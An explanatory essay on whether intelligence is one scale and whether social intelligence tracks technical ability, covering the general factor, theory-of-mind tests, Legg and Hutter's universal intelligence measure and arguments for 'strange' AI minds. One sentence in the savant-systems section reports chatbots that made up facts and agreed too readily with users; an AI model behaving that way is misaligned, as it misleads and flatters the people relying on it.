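# Whether general intelligence is a single scale, and whether social intelligence comes with technical ability

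## What it means to put intelligence on one scale

General intelligence is the ability to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. People often speak of it as a quantity, saying that an ape has more of it than a mouse and an adult more than a toddler. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) place machines on the same scale and mark a "human level" on it. On the single-scale view, this way of speaking is roughly right, and one could in principle rank minds of every kind from less to more intelligent.

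People who ask whether intelligence is a single scale often also ask whether a mind with strong technical ability must be socially intelligent. Technical ability is skill in areas such as mathematics, programming, engineering and natural science. Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and act well with them, which includes persuading, cooperating and detecting deceit.

Whether intelligence is a single scale and whether social intelligence comes with technical ability are separate questions. Even if one scale describes intelligence well in general, someone who ranks high on it may not be good with people. Marks in different subjects can rise and fall together across the pupils of a school, so that a single average describes most of them well, and the school can still contain a girl who is brilliant at physics and very bad at telling when her friends are upset. Social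 and technical skill might also go together in every mind while some other ability, such as memory for places, varies independently, so that no single ranking holds for all abilities.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Intelligence is a single scale" can mean at least three different things:

- The ranking claim: of any two minds, one is at least as intelligent as the other.
- The summary claim: one number per test-taker preserves most of the information in a whole set of test scores.
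- The cause claim: a single underlying capacity produces the scores, and people who do well on many tests do so because they have a lot of it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call the ranking claim, softened by "roughly", the linear model. The summary claim is about data, so it can be true for one population and set of tests and false for another. The cause claim is about what goes on inside a mind.

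In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe a position they call intelligence realism. Realists hold that a single universal process constitutes intelligence, that science can discover this process, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. People who accept one of these claims tend to accept the others. Pluralists deny all three. Oldenburg and colleagues think most AI researchers lean one way or the other without stating it. They add that even if a best possible way of solving problems exists, systems need not fall on a single scale, because different systems might be optimal under different limits on computing resources.

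### Three agents and two tests

Ranking agents by intelligence is harder when each is better at a different task. In an invented example, agent A scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in social tasks, agent B scores 5 and 6, and agent C scores 4 and 2. A and B both beat C on both tests, so any sensible ranking puts C last. To rank A against B, someone has to decide how much each test counts.

| Weight on mathematics | A | B | C | Order |
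|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.5 | 5.25 | 3.5 | A, B, C |
| 50% | 6 | 5.5 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 25% | 4.5 | 5.75 | 2.5 | B, A, C |

If *w* is the weight on mathematics and 1 − *w* the weight on social tasks, A's total is 3 + 6*w* and B's is 6 − *w*. A has the higher total whenever *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%. The scores give no reason to choose a weight above 3/7 rather than below it.

Even with equal weights, the ranking can depend on how the scores are averaged. One can add the scores and halve the sum, or multiply them and take the square root, which penalises a weak spot more heavily. Multiplying gives A about 5.2 and B about 5.5, so B now leads. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) scores AI models under a range of such averages for a similar reason.

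The overall ranking also depends on the units used for each test. Suppose the examiner doubles every social mark. Everyone keeps the same place on that test, but A now has 6, B has 12 and C has 4, and equal weights put B ahead of A by 8.5 to 7.5. Combining the marks therefore requires deciding whether a point in mathematics is worth a point in social tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares this problem with measuring length and temperature, where people fixed familiar reference points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and then settled which arithmetic makes sense on the scale. It also raises the worry that a common scale for humans and AI systems is wishful thinking because difficulty works so differently for them.

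Philosophers of language have studied a more general form of this puzzle. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) examine words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", which depend on several dimensions. They borrow tools from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one group ranking, and treat each dimension as a voter. C came last because of a principle called Weak Pareto, that whatever is better on every dimension is better overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden regard this principle as almost incontestable.

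Weak Pareto conflicts with other reasonable requirements if only the order of scores on each dimension is meaningful. This is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, applied to dimensions instead of voters. With at least three things to rank, no rule can do all of the following: give a complete and consistent ranking for every possible set of scores, satisfy Weak Pareto, compare any two things using only their own scores, and prevent any one dimension from always overriding the rest.

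One option is to accept that some pairs of minds cannot be ranked. Under a strict rule, one mind is at least as intelligent as another only if it does at least as well on every dimension, which leaves A and B unranked. Another option is to allow comparisons of units across dimensions. This makes weighted sums possible, but there are unlimited ways to choose the weights.

On the view D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour, the ranking claim still holds, because one of the two agents is at least as intelligent as the other, but it may be indeterminate which. Suppose agent A's social score rises from 3 to 6 in tiny steps. At 6, A equals B socially and is still far better at mathematics, so by then A is surely more intelligent. Yet no single step seems to make the difference. Vague words generally behave like this (nobody can name the grain of sand that turns a pile into a heap).

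That reply saves the ranking claim, but a ranking with no determinate answer for A and B is not much help to someone who wants to know which of them to hire or which is more dangerous. How much this matters depends on how common such pairs are. D'Ambrosio and Hedden remark that extremely high verbal intelligence rarely comes with extremely poor spatial reasoning. If most minds are similarly good, middling or bad at everything, most pairs will be like A and C, and the choice of weights will seldom change their order.

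### Correlation and the general factor

The basic statistical tool for checking whether abilities go together is correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. At +1 the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and at −1 on a falling one. At 0 a straight line does not help predict one score from the other.

For correlations in between, it helps to measure scores in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If two tests correlate at 0.70, people who are 2 standard deviations above average on one are, on average, 1.4 above on the other (2 × 0.70). If the tests correlate at 0.30, they are on average only 0.6 above.

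The positive manifold is the finding, first described by the psychologist Charles Spearman, that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* gives the example that people who score above average in verbal reasoning tend to score above average in numerical reasoning too.

Principal component analysis reduces a table of such scores to a few summary numbers for each test-taker. The first is the weighted sum of the scores that spreads the test-takers out the most, with a cap on the overall size of the weights because larger weights would otherwise increase the spread. Each later number is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

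With two tests, the whole procedure can be shown on a chart. Each person is a dot, with one test along the bottom and the other up the side. If the tests have the same spread and correlate at 0.70, the dots form a cigar-shaped cloud that slopes upwards. The cloud's long axis is the sum of the two scores, and its short axis is the difference. The long axis accounts for (1 + 0.70)/2, or 85%, of the variation. At a correlation of 0.30 it accounts for 65%. At zero the cloud is round, and any single axis accounts for half.

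The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what different test scores share. Researchers usually extract it with factor analysis, which separates the shared part of each score from the part specific to one test. *The Role of Non-Cognitive Factors in the SAT Remains Unclear* describes a case with only two scores, the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. Here *g* represents what varies together in the two scores.

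A general factor can exist alongside more specific abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* describes the dominant model of human test scores as having three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

These methods don't settle the order of A and B, even though the weights come from data rather than opinion, because the weights depend on which people were tested and which tests they took. A battery of ten mathematics tests and one social test will usually yield a main component weighted heavily towards mathematics. There is also no special reason to apply weights worked out on humans to octopuses or language models.

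### From a summary to a cause

*Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* reports that most researchers accept that *g* can describe the positive correlations among cognitive test scores. Researchers still disagree about what *g* is. Spearman suggested mental energy, and others have proposed mental speed.

*The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* (Navarro, Goring and Conway, 2021) describes the two main readings of *g*. On the "reflective" reading, *g* is a real general ability that helps to cause performance on every test. On the "formative" reading, it causes nothing and is an index computed from the test scores, much as a price index is computed from prices.

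A general factor can appear without a general ability. Suppose three unrelated mental processes, *p*, *q* and *r*, vary equally from person to person. One test draws on *p* and *q*, another on *q* and *r*, and a third on *r* and *p*. Every pair of tests shares one process, so every pair correlates, at 0.5 if each score is the sum of its two processes. Principal component analysis will find one main component that accounts for two thirds of the total variation, even though no process contributes to all three tests. In this case the summary claim is true, or true enough, but the cause claim is false.

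Process overlap theory, the formative account that Navarro and colleagues discuss, is similar to this but more realistic. It holds that tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, and that processes of attention and control are used in more tests than specialised ones are. So we can't decide between the two readings from the positive manifold alone.

How people differ from one another is also a separate question from how any one of them works. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine tasks of perceptual speed, memory for events and working memory on about 100 days each, over roughly six months. They computed the usual correlations across people, and also correlations within each person across days, which show whether someone's speed was better than usual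 on days when their working memory was. The general factor was much less prominent within people than between them, and the within-person patterns varied from one individual to the next.

The study measured daily ups and downs, not lasting strengths and weaknesses, and none of its nine tasks was social, so it does not show how uneven people's abilities are. Its results are still a reason not to treat *g* as a description of how one person's mind is organized.

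A general factor of intelligence can exist even if many people have uneven abilities. If mathematical and social scores correlate at 0.70, a high figure, and follow the usual bell curve, about one in forty people who are 2 standard deviations above average in mathematics will be below average socially. At a correlation of 0.30, it is about one in four. A mind from outside the human population, such as an AI system, need not follow the human correlation.

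### Social intelligence and theory of mind

The idea that social intelligence is separate from other kinds of intelligence goes back at least to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 distinguished between the abilities to handle ideas, objects and people. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, point out that his definition has two parts, understanding others and acting "wisely in human relations", and that most later definitions keep only one. A person can have one ability without the other. For example, they may understand exactly why a colleague is offended and still say the wrong thing.

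Social intelligence has proved hard to measure. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test asked people, among other things, to pick the mental state behind a statement and the best ending for a joke. According to Weis and Süß, its scores correlated up to 0.70 with verbal academic intelligence, and there was no evidence that they correlated with other measures of social intelligence. A written test of social skill also tests reading, so some of its correlation with academic ability may come from the format.

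Theory of mind is the part of social intelligence we use to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether the chimpanzee has "a theory of mind". In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) take the "a" to suggest that there can be several theories of mind, and that an adult's may differ from a chimpanzee's or a three-year-old's.

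They propose writing such a theory as a small programming language. In one example, Zoe wants to meet Ali, who has gone to a bar, but she does not know which one. A program that sends Zoe to wherever Ali is will not run, because she would be acting on information she does not have. Her choice has to depend on where she thinks he is.

The false-belief test checks whether someone keeps that distinction. In the best-known version an experimenter acts out a story with two dolls:

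1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away.
2. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back and wants her marble.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the marble is there. A child who answers from the facts alone will point to the box. The story has to involve a false belief because, if Sally had watched the move, reasoning from her belief and reasoning from the facts would give the same answer. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted the procedure from an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Leslie (1994) notes that children can solve it by about the age of four.

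Passing the test shows rather little about social intelligence as a whole, since a child can know where Sally will look and have no idea how to comfort her. Failing is also ambiguous, because the child has to follow a story and hold back the first answer that comes to mind, and either could be the obstacle. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in its basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but the child can answer correctly without thinking about a mind. A child who gets the photograph right and the belief wrong probably has trouble with beliefs in particular, while a child who gets both wrong may just find the story hard.

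## The case for a single scale

Writers who rank minds on a single scale often picture a ladder, with a mouse on a low rung, a chimpanzee above it, people above the chimpanzee, and many empty rungs above people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He observes that in everyday life the scale seems to run from the "village idiot" up to Einstein, because other humans are the only minds we deal with socially. On the longer scale he prefers, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the low end.

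Yudkowsky bases this spacing on how brains are built. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps differ by a few minor genetic tweaks. Both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee. Some people accept the line but dispute the spacing. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

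In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the mathematician I. J. Good had already given a reason to care about the unoccupied levels above human intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the comparison of the village idiot with Einstein. In passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, it describes a machine that matches one human, later matches all of humanity combined, and then goes far beyond. If human intelligence covers only a short part of the scale, a machine that improves steadily will pass through that part quickly.

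The ladder implies distances as well as an order, and brain design is weak evidence for the distances. The research group AI Impacts points out in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. Yet AI surpassed the abilities of a dead person years ago and did not then quickly surpass living people. AI Impacts also suggests that much of the variation in human intelligence may come from harmful mutations. If so, the width of the human range reflects a balance between new mutations and natural selection, and is a poor guide to how long engineers will need to build AI that crosses it.

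Yudkowsky's position is more qualified than his drawing. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares answer no on a page titled *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* But they maintain that there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans. On another page, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they note that in thirty years humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry and chimpanzees won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever explains such facts, much as people could talk about fire before they understood combustion.

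A count of prizes measures what a species has achieved, though, and achievement may not be proportional to intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes this objection to Bostrom in a review quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*. He argues that brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power.

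### Looking for a unit

A single scale of intelligence needs a definition of what it measures. Yudkowsky and Soares offer part of one in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. They divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a goal, and they argue that there is essentially one good way to score predictions.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, she does best to exaggerate, because announcing 100% scores 0.8 on average and announcing 80% scores only 0.68. If her score is the natural logarithm of that probability, she does best to announce her real estimate. Announcing 80% then averages −0.50, announcing 90% averages −0.54, and announcing 100% scores minus infinity if the day is dry. The logarithmic rule also gives the same total whether she forecasts rain and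 wind as one combined question or as two. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, no other rule has both properties.

They do not claim as much for steering, because agents steer towards different things. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. Even for prediction, the rule only scores answers and does not determine which questions to ask. A forecaster who is excellent on planets and poor on people will beat one with the reverse strengths if most of the questions are about planets. So the weighting problem remains, because the ranking depends on the mix of questions.

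### The universal intelligence measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this definition into a formula that includes every task a computer could set, so they didn't have to choose which tasks to include.

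In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, but a clever player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog, or to an arbitrary machine.

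The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**, summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
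- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
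- Σ is the instruction to add up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

The cap on total reward lets Legg and Hutter avoid choosing one rule for weighing early rewards against later ones. That choice can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn from then on. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Discounting later rewards at a chosen rate could decide between them, but it would add an adjustable number to the definition. Legg and Hutter instead let each environment determine how much reward it gives early and late, within the cap.

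Simple environments weigh more for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter also want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns does well in simple environments, which count more toward its score.

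An environment is simple here if its program is short, however hard it is for the agent. An enormously complicated environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is very easy, but it gets a low weight because its program is long.

A toy calculation shows how the sum works. It has only three environments, and a perfect player would get a total reward of 1 in each. A simple learner keeps statistics on its last few moves and plans two steps ahead, while a chess program plays perfect chess and gets a little reward elsewhere by luck. The scores and program lengths are invented, and real programs would be much longer.

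| Environment | Program length | Weight | Learner | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press two buttons alternately | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Give up a small reward now for a larger one later | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Play chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner's total is 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.275. The chess program's is about 0.038. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score lower than a very basic learner because it fails in environments with the simplest patterns. They rank a few simple agents in this way, each more flexible than the last. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises Υ and that no computer could run, ranks highest.

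The formula does not clearly reproduce the ladder. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The formula also gives little weight to social intelligence. A conversation with a person may belong to E, the formula's set of environments, if a computer could simulate the person, but the program would be so long that an agent could fail badly there and lose almost nothing from its total.

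Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test from the definition in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. Without that principle, the formula still needs weights but has no reason to use these particular ones.

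### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A program that plays chess is long in most languages but very short in one with a built-in chess command. The reference machine serves as the language, and the formula does not specify which machine to use.

If the toy environments are put on a machine with chess built in, where chess takes 1 bit and the other two take 5 and 6, the weights become 1/2 for chess and 1/32 and 1/64 for the others. The learner's total falls to about 0.08 and the chess program's rises to about 0.50, so their order reverses although neither agent has changed.

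The choice of universal machine can change weights greatly, though mathematicians often treat it as harmless when they use Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so switching machines changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits. But each bit removed from a program's length doubles the weight. In the example, chess became 9 bits shorter, which multiplied its weight by 512. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents.

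Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far this can go. Any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing at all, comes as close as you like to the maximum score on some choice of weights. AIXI itself can come close to zero. The construction for AIXI is short:

1. Look up AIXI's first action.
2. Define an environment in which that action brings a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action brings a reward of 1 for ever.
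3. Give this environment 99% of the weight and share the remaining 1% among all environments in the usual way.

AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Every environment still has some weight, so the rigged weights satisfy the formal definition as well as the original ones do. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

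The choice of machine matters less for predicting than for acting. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that for sequences a computer can generate, changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. A predictor can recover from a bad start because it sees the right answer after every guess, whereas an agent learns only about the actions it takes. If an agent's initial weights make it expect disaster from anything unfamiliar, it never tries unfamiliar actions and so never finds out that it was wrong.

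Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines that produce their worst cases unnatural. Legg and Hutter propose using only simple machines. They expect that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, which cope with many kinds of environment. They also found that the ranking of their basic agents changed fairly little across natural choices of machine.

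It is hard to say what makes a machine natural, though. Markus Müller tried to define the simplest machines by the length of the programs they need to imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. One could require that short programs be able to translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. A length limit also does little to prevent rigging that favours simple behaviour. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the translation program grows with the complexity of the favoured behaviour, so a machine rigged to favour doing nothing would need only a short program.

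The reply works well for only some pairs of agents. A learner that exploits patterns should score higher than an agent that acts at random on any machine a reasonable person would pick. But the learner and the chess program have opposite strengths, so which ranks higher depends on how much chess counts, and the choice of machine indirectly determines that.

### Vague quantities and large differences

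Many defenders of a single scale don't give a formula for it. They point out that people often make true comparisons using words that nobody has defined exactly. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) makes this point through satire, with seven mock arguments that machines can never become larger than humans. In a passage reprinted in the AGI Friday newsletter's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, the mock argument is that "human-level largeness" could mean human height, volume or weight. Since there are endless ways to measure size, any future machine will surely be larger than humans by some measures and smaller by others.

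The conclusion is absurd because a container ship is larger than a person on any measure of size anyone would use. When the differences are large, the answer can be clear even if there are many measures. Likewise, the fact that intelligence has many dimensions does not by itself show that no machine could be more intelligent than a human.

The same analogy has harder cases. A giraffe is taller than an elephant but weighs less. Both are larger than a mouse, but which of the two is larger depends on whether we mean height or weight. Geometry also links the measures of size, while the measures of intelligence may have no such link. An animal that doubles in every direction has eight times the volume and, at the same density, eight times the weight. No comparable law guarantees that a mind that doubles its skill at algebra will get better at comforting a friend. Whether an AI system resembles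 the ship or the giraffe therefore depends on its actual abilities.

AGI Friday accepts that AI abilities are uneven and proposes defining artificial general intelligence as the point at which people can no longer find anything they do better than AI. This removes the weighting problem by definition, since a machine that passes is at least as good as people at everything they can think to check. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped develop the argument, doubts that AI will reach that point. He expects even very skilled systems to keep some weaknesses that look foolish to us and to work around them where they can, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room.

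The newsletter also concedes that humans do not beat chimpanzees at every mental task, but says its argument does not need them to. It attributes the danger of AI to the ability to reshape the world as humans do. That worry is sensible, but the claim is narrower than the single-scale view. A few abilities could make a system dangerous even if it had no definite place on a single scale of intelligence.

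### Better at everything

The vagueness of "intelligence" matters least when one mind is better than another at every task. If agent A beats agent C at both mathematics and social tasks, A ranks higher however we weight the two abilities and whatever units we measure them in.

Good's definition has this form. A machine that surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities is more intelligent than any person under every weighting, so Good did not need to choose one. His argument for an intelligence explosion depends on only one ability, designing machines. But dominance gives only an order, so it does not show that Einstein is close to the village idiot or that a machine is twice as intelligent as last year's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that anyone who says intelligence will grow exponentially needs a quantity to put on the vertical axis.

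No agent is literally better than another at everything. Leike and Hutter proved that for any two agents that behave differently, some environment that a computer could simulate favours the apparently weaker one. Legg and Hutter give an example. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note and answering "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note a sensible player has settled on "Yes", but in this game the thirteenth "Yes" gets the player shot, so a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by saying "No".

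Since nobody would count that in the dim player's favour, the dominance defence needs a list of tasks that matter. On a reasonable list, one mind may well beat another at nearly every task. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this weaker version in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*. They grant that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there is no obvious way to say who is smarter. But they think it silly to insist that the siblings are equally smart if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

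The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose the sister leads by one point on each of the two thousand skills and the brother leads by one point on his. His overall score is higher only if his skill carries more than half of the total weight, which would be hard to justify. If he leads by ten points, a weight of about 9% is enough.

Counting skills can mislead, however, because the count depends on how the skills are divided. Two thousand skills may include solving eighteen hundred kinds of equation, while the brother's one skill might be understanding people, which could be split into persuasion, comfort, teaching, negotiation and hundreds more. Near-dominance is convincing when the winner stays ahead under any sensible division of the tasks. A system that is brilliant at technical work but poor with people could appear close to dominant on one list and far from it on another.

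Dominance cannot rank minds with opposite strengths, such as A and the more sociable B. A very large difference in one ability only partly solves this. If we extend the mathematics scale and raise A's score from 9 to 90, A comes out ahead whenever mathematics has more than about 3% of the weight, down from 43%. Most people would then call A more intelligent. But the extra 81 points don't help A calm a frightened patient, and B is still the better choice for that job.

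A defender of the single scale can answer that pairs like A and B are rare. The general factor in people is some evidence for this, and the Epoch Capabilities Index similarly combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Some go further and say that social skill is just general intelligence applied to people. On that view, A's low social score would need a special explanation, such as little interest in people or little practice with them.

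## The case for many dimensions

Critics of the single scale think that minds with opposite strengths, like agents A and B, are common, especially once the comparison takes in other species and machines. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a careful recent argument for this view. They accept that some minds are more general than others. But they deny that general intelligence is one capacity, or that anyone can turn it into a single number without arbitrary choices. Their argument has five steps:

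1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information.
2. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
3. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a mind can do well with one kind and badly with another.
4. No list of these kinds is the uniquely correct one, and neither is any way of weighting them.
5. Any single score therefore depends on choices that someone else could reasonably make differently.

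Legg and Hutter could accept the first two steps, since their definition also mentions goals and a wide range of environments. The disagreement starts at step 4, because Legg and Hutter weighted environments by program length, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel think no weighting is better justified than every alternative.

Vision shows why it is hard even to list the abilities that make up intelligence. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers found when they tried to copy it, but it is not obvious that this skill belongs with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving it out would omit much of what human minds do, while including it means deciding how much it counts compared with understanding speech or responding to emotional cues. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone making all these decisions and building Model X, which gives a system an intelligence of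 3.56. They say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

Using human abilities as the standard does not solve this. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so one can ask why they are not the standard. A standard based on dolphins could include echolocation, which humans do poorly. People also achieve their goals in only a few kinds of environment, and almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or in midair.

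How often Models X and Y rank people differently depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. Suppose mathematics has three quarters of the weight in Model X and social skill has one quarter, and Model Y reverses these weights. If the two abilities follow the bell curve and have a correlation of 0.70, the models will put two randomly chosen people in opposite orders about 13% of the time. This rises to 22% at a correlation of 0.30 and 30% at zero. If strength in one ability tends to come with weakness in the other, with a correlation of −0.50, it reaches 45%, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated rankings.

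Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single number loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the dimensions are weakly correlated.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest calling an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles human intelligence and "strange" to the degree that it does not. The resemblance can be outward, in what a mind gets right and wrong, or inward, in how it works. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only for outward familiarity.

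An octopus's mind is less familiar to us than a dog's, but both animals, like people, have to find food and mates. AI systems do not share that history, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to be stranger than any animal. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and to mix brilliant answers with mistakes that few people would make.

Whether intelligence has one dimension or many affects what we should infer from odd errors. Researchers can change an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that labels images gets it badly wrong. Some critics take this as proof that the program never grasped the categories it was using. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply with a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such programs respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. On a single scale, a program that mistakes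 a strawberry for a toy poodle would seem far below us. If intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only that the program has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, since optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

IQ scores may correlate with other abilities within the human species, but a language model with a high IQ score need not have those abilities. Likewise, proving a hard theorem doesn't show that a machine can tell when someone is upset.

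Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this argument only to failures on a single task or a small range of tasks. A system that fails at hundreds of unrelated everyday tasks is bad at everyday tasks, however strange its intelligence is. A single blind spot can also matter a great deal, for example if the image program is steering a car.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw two lessons about moral standing. If intelligence matters morally in itself, a system could deserve moral concern even if its intelligence is nothing like ours. But intelligence may matter only because it tends to come with something else, such as sentience (the capacity to feel). A strange mind might then have intelligence without sentience, and we could infer little from its intelligence about how to treat it.

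A post in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, gives a related reason to worry about scales of intelligence. People have often treated a ranking of general intelligence as a ranking of worth, and a century ago eugenicists used low IQ scores to argue for forced sterilisation. If machines come to outrank people, the same habit would lead us to value people less than machines. The post acknowledges that there is no logical link between measuring intelligence and measuring worth, so the concern is a reason to use the scale carefully, not evidence that it is wrong.

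### Savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a savant system, an AI with extreme strengths and significant weaknesses compared with people. The name alludes to savant syndrome in humans. An earlier paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), used "savant" for any computing system that far exceeds people in only one or a few areas, including a pocket calculator.

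In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) counts chatbots such as ChatGPT as general intelligences because they combine material from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations, as dogs and octopuses also do. The chatbots she describes could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they made up facts and agreed too readily with their users.

Schneider uses savant systems to challenge what she calls the Standard View. On this view, AI will first reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that it performs like a normal human on cognitive tasks, and will then improve itself until it is superintelligent. She argues that the human-like stage may never come:

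1. Chatbots already far exceed people in some ways, such as speed and access to information.
2. Their makers will try to fix the weaknesses but have no reason to reduce the strengths just to satisfy a definition.
3. So even a chatbot with no weaknesses left would not perform like a normal human, because it would be much better at some things.

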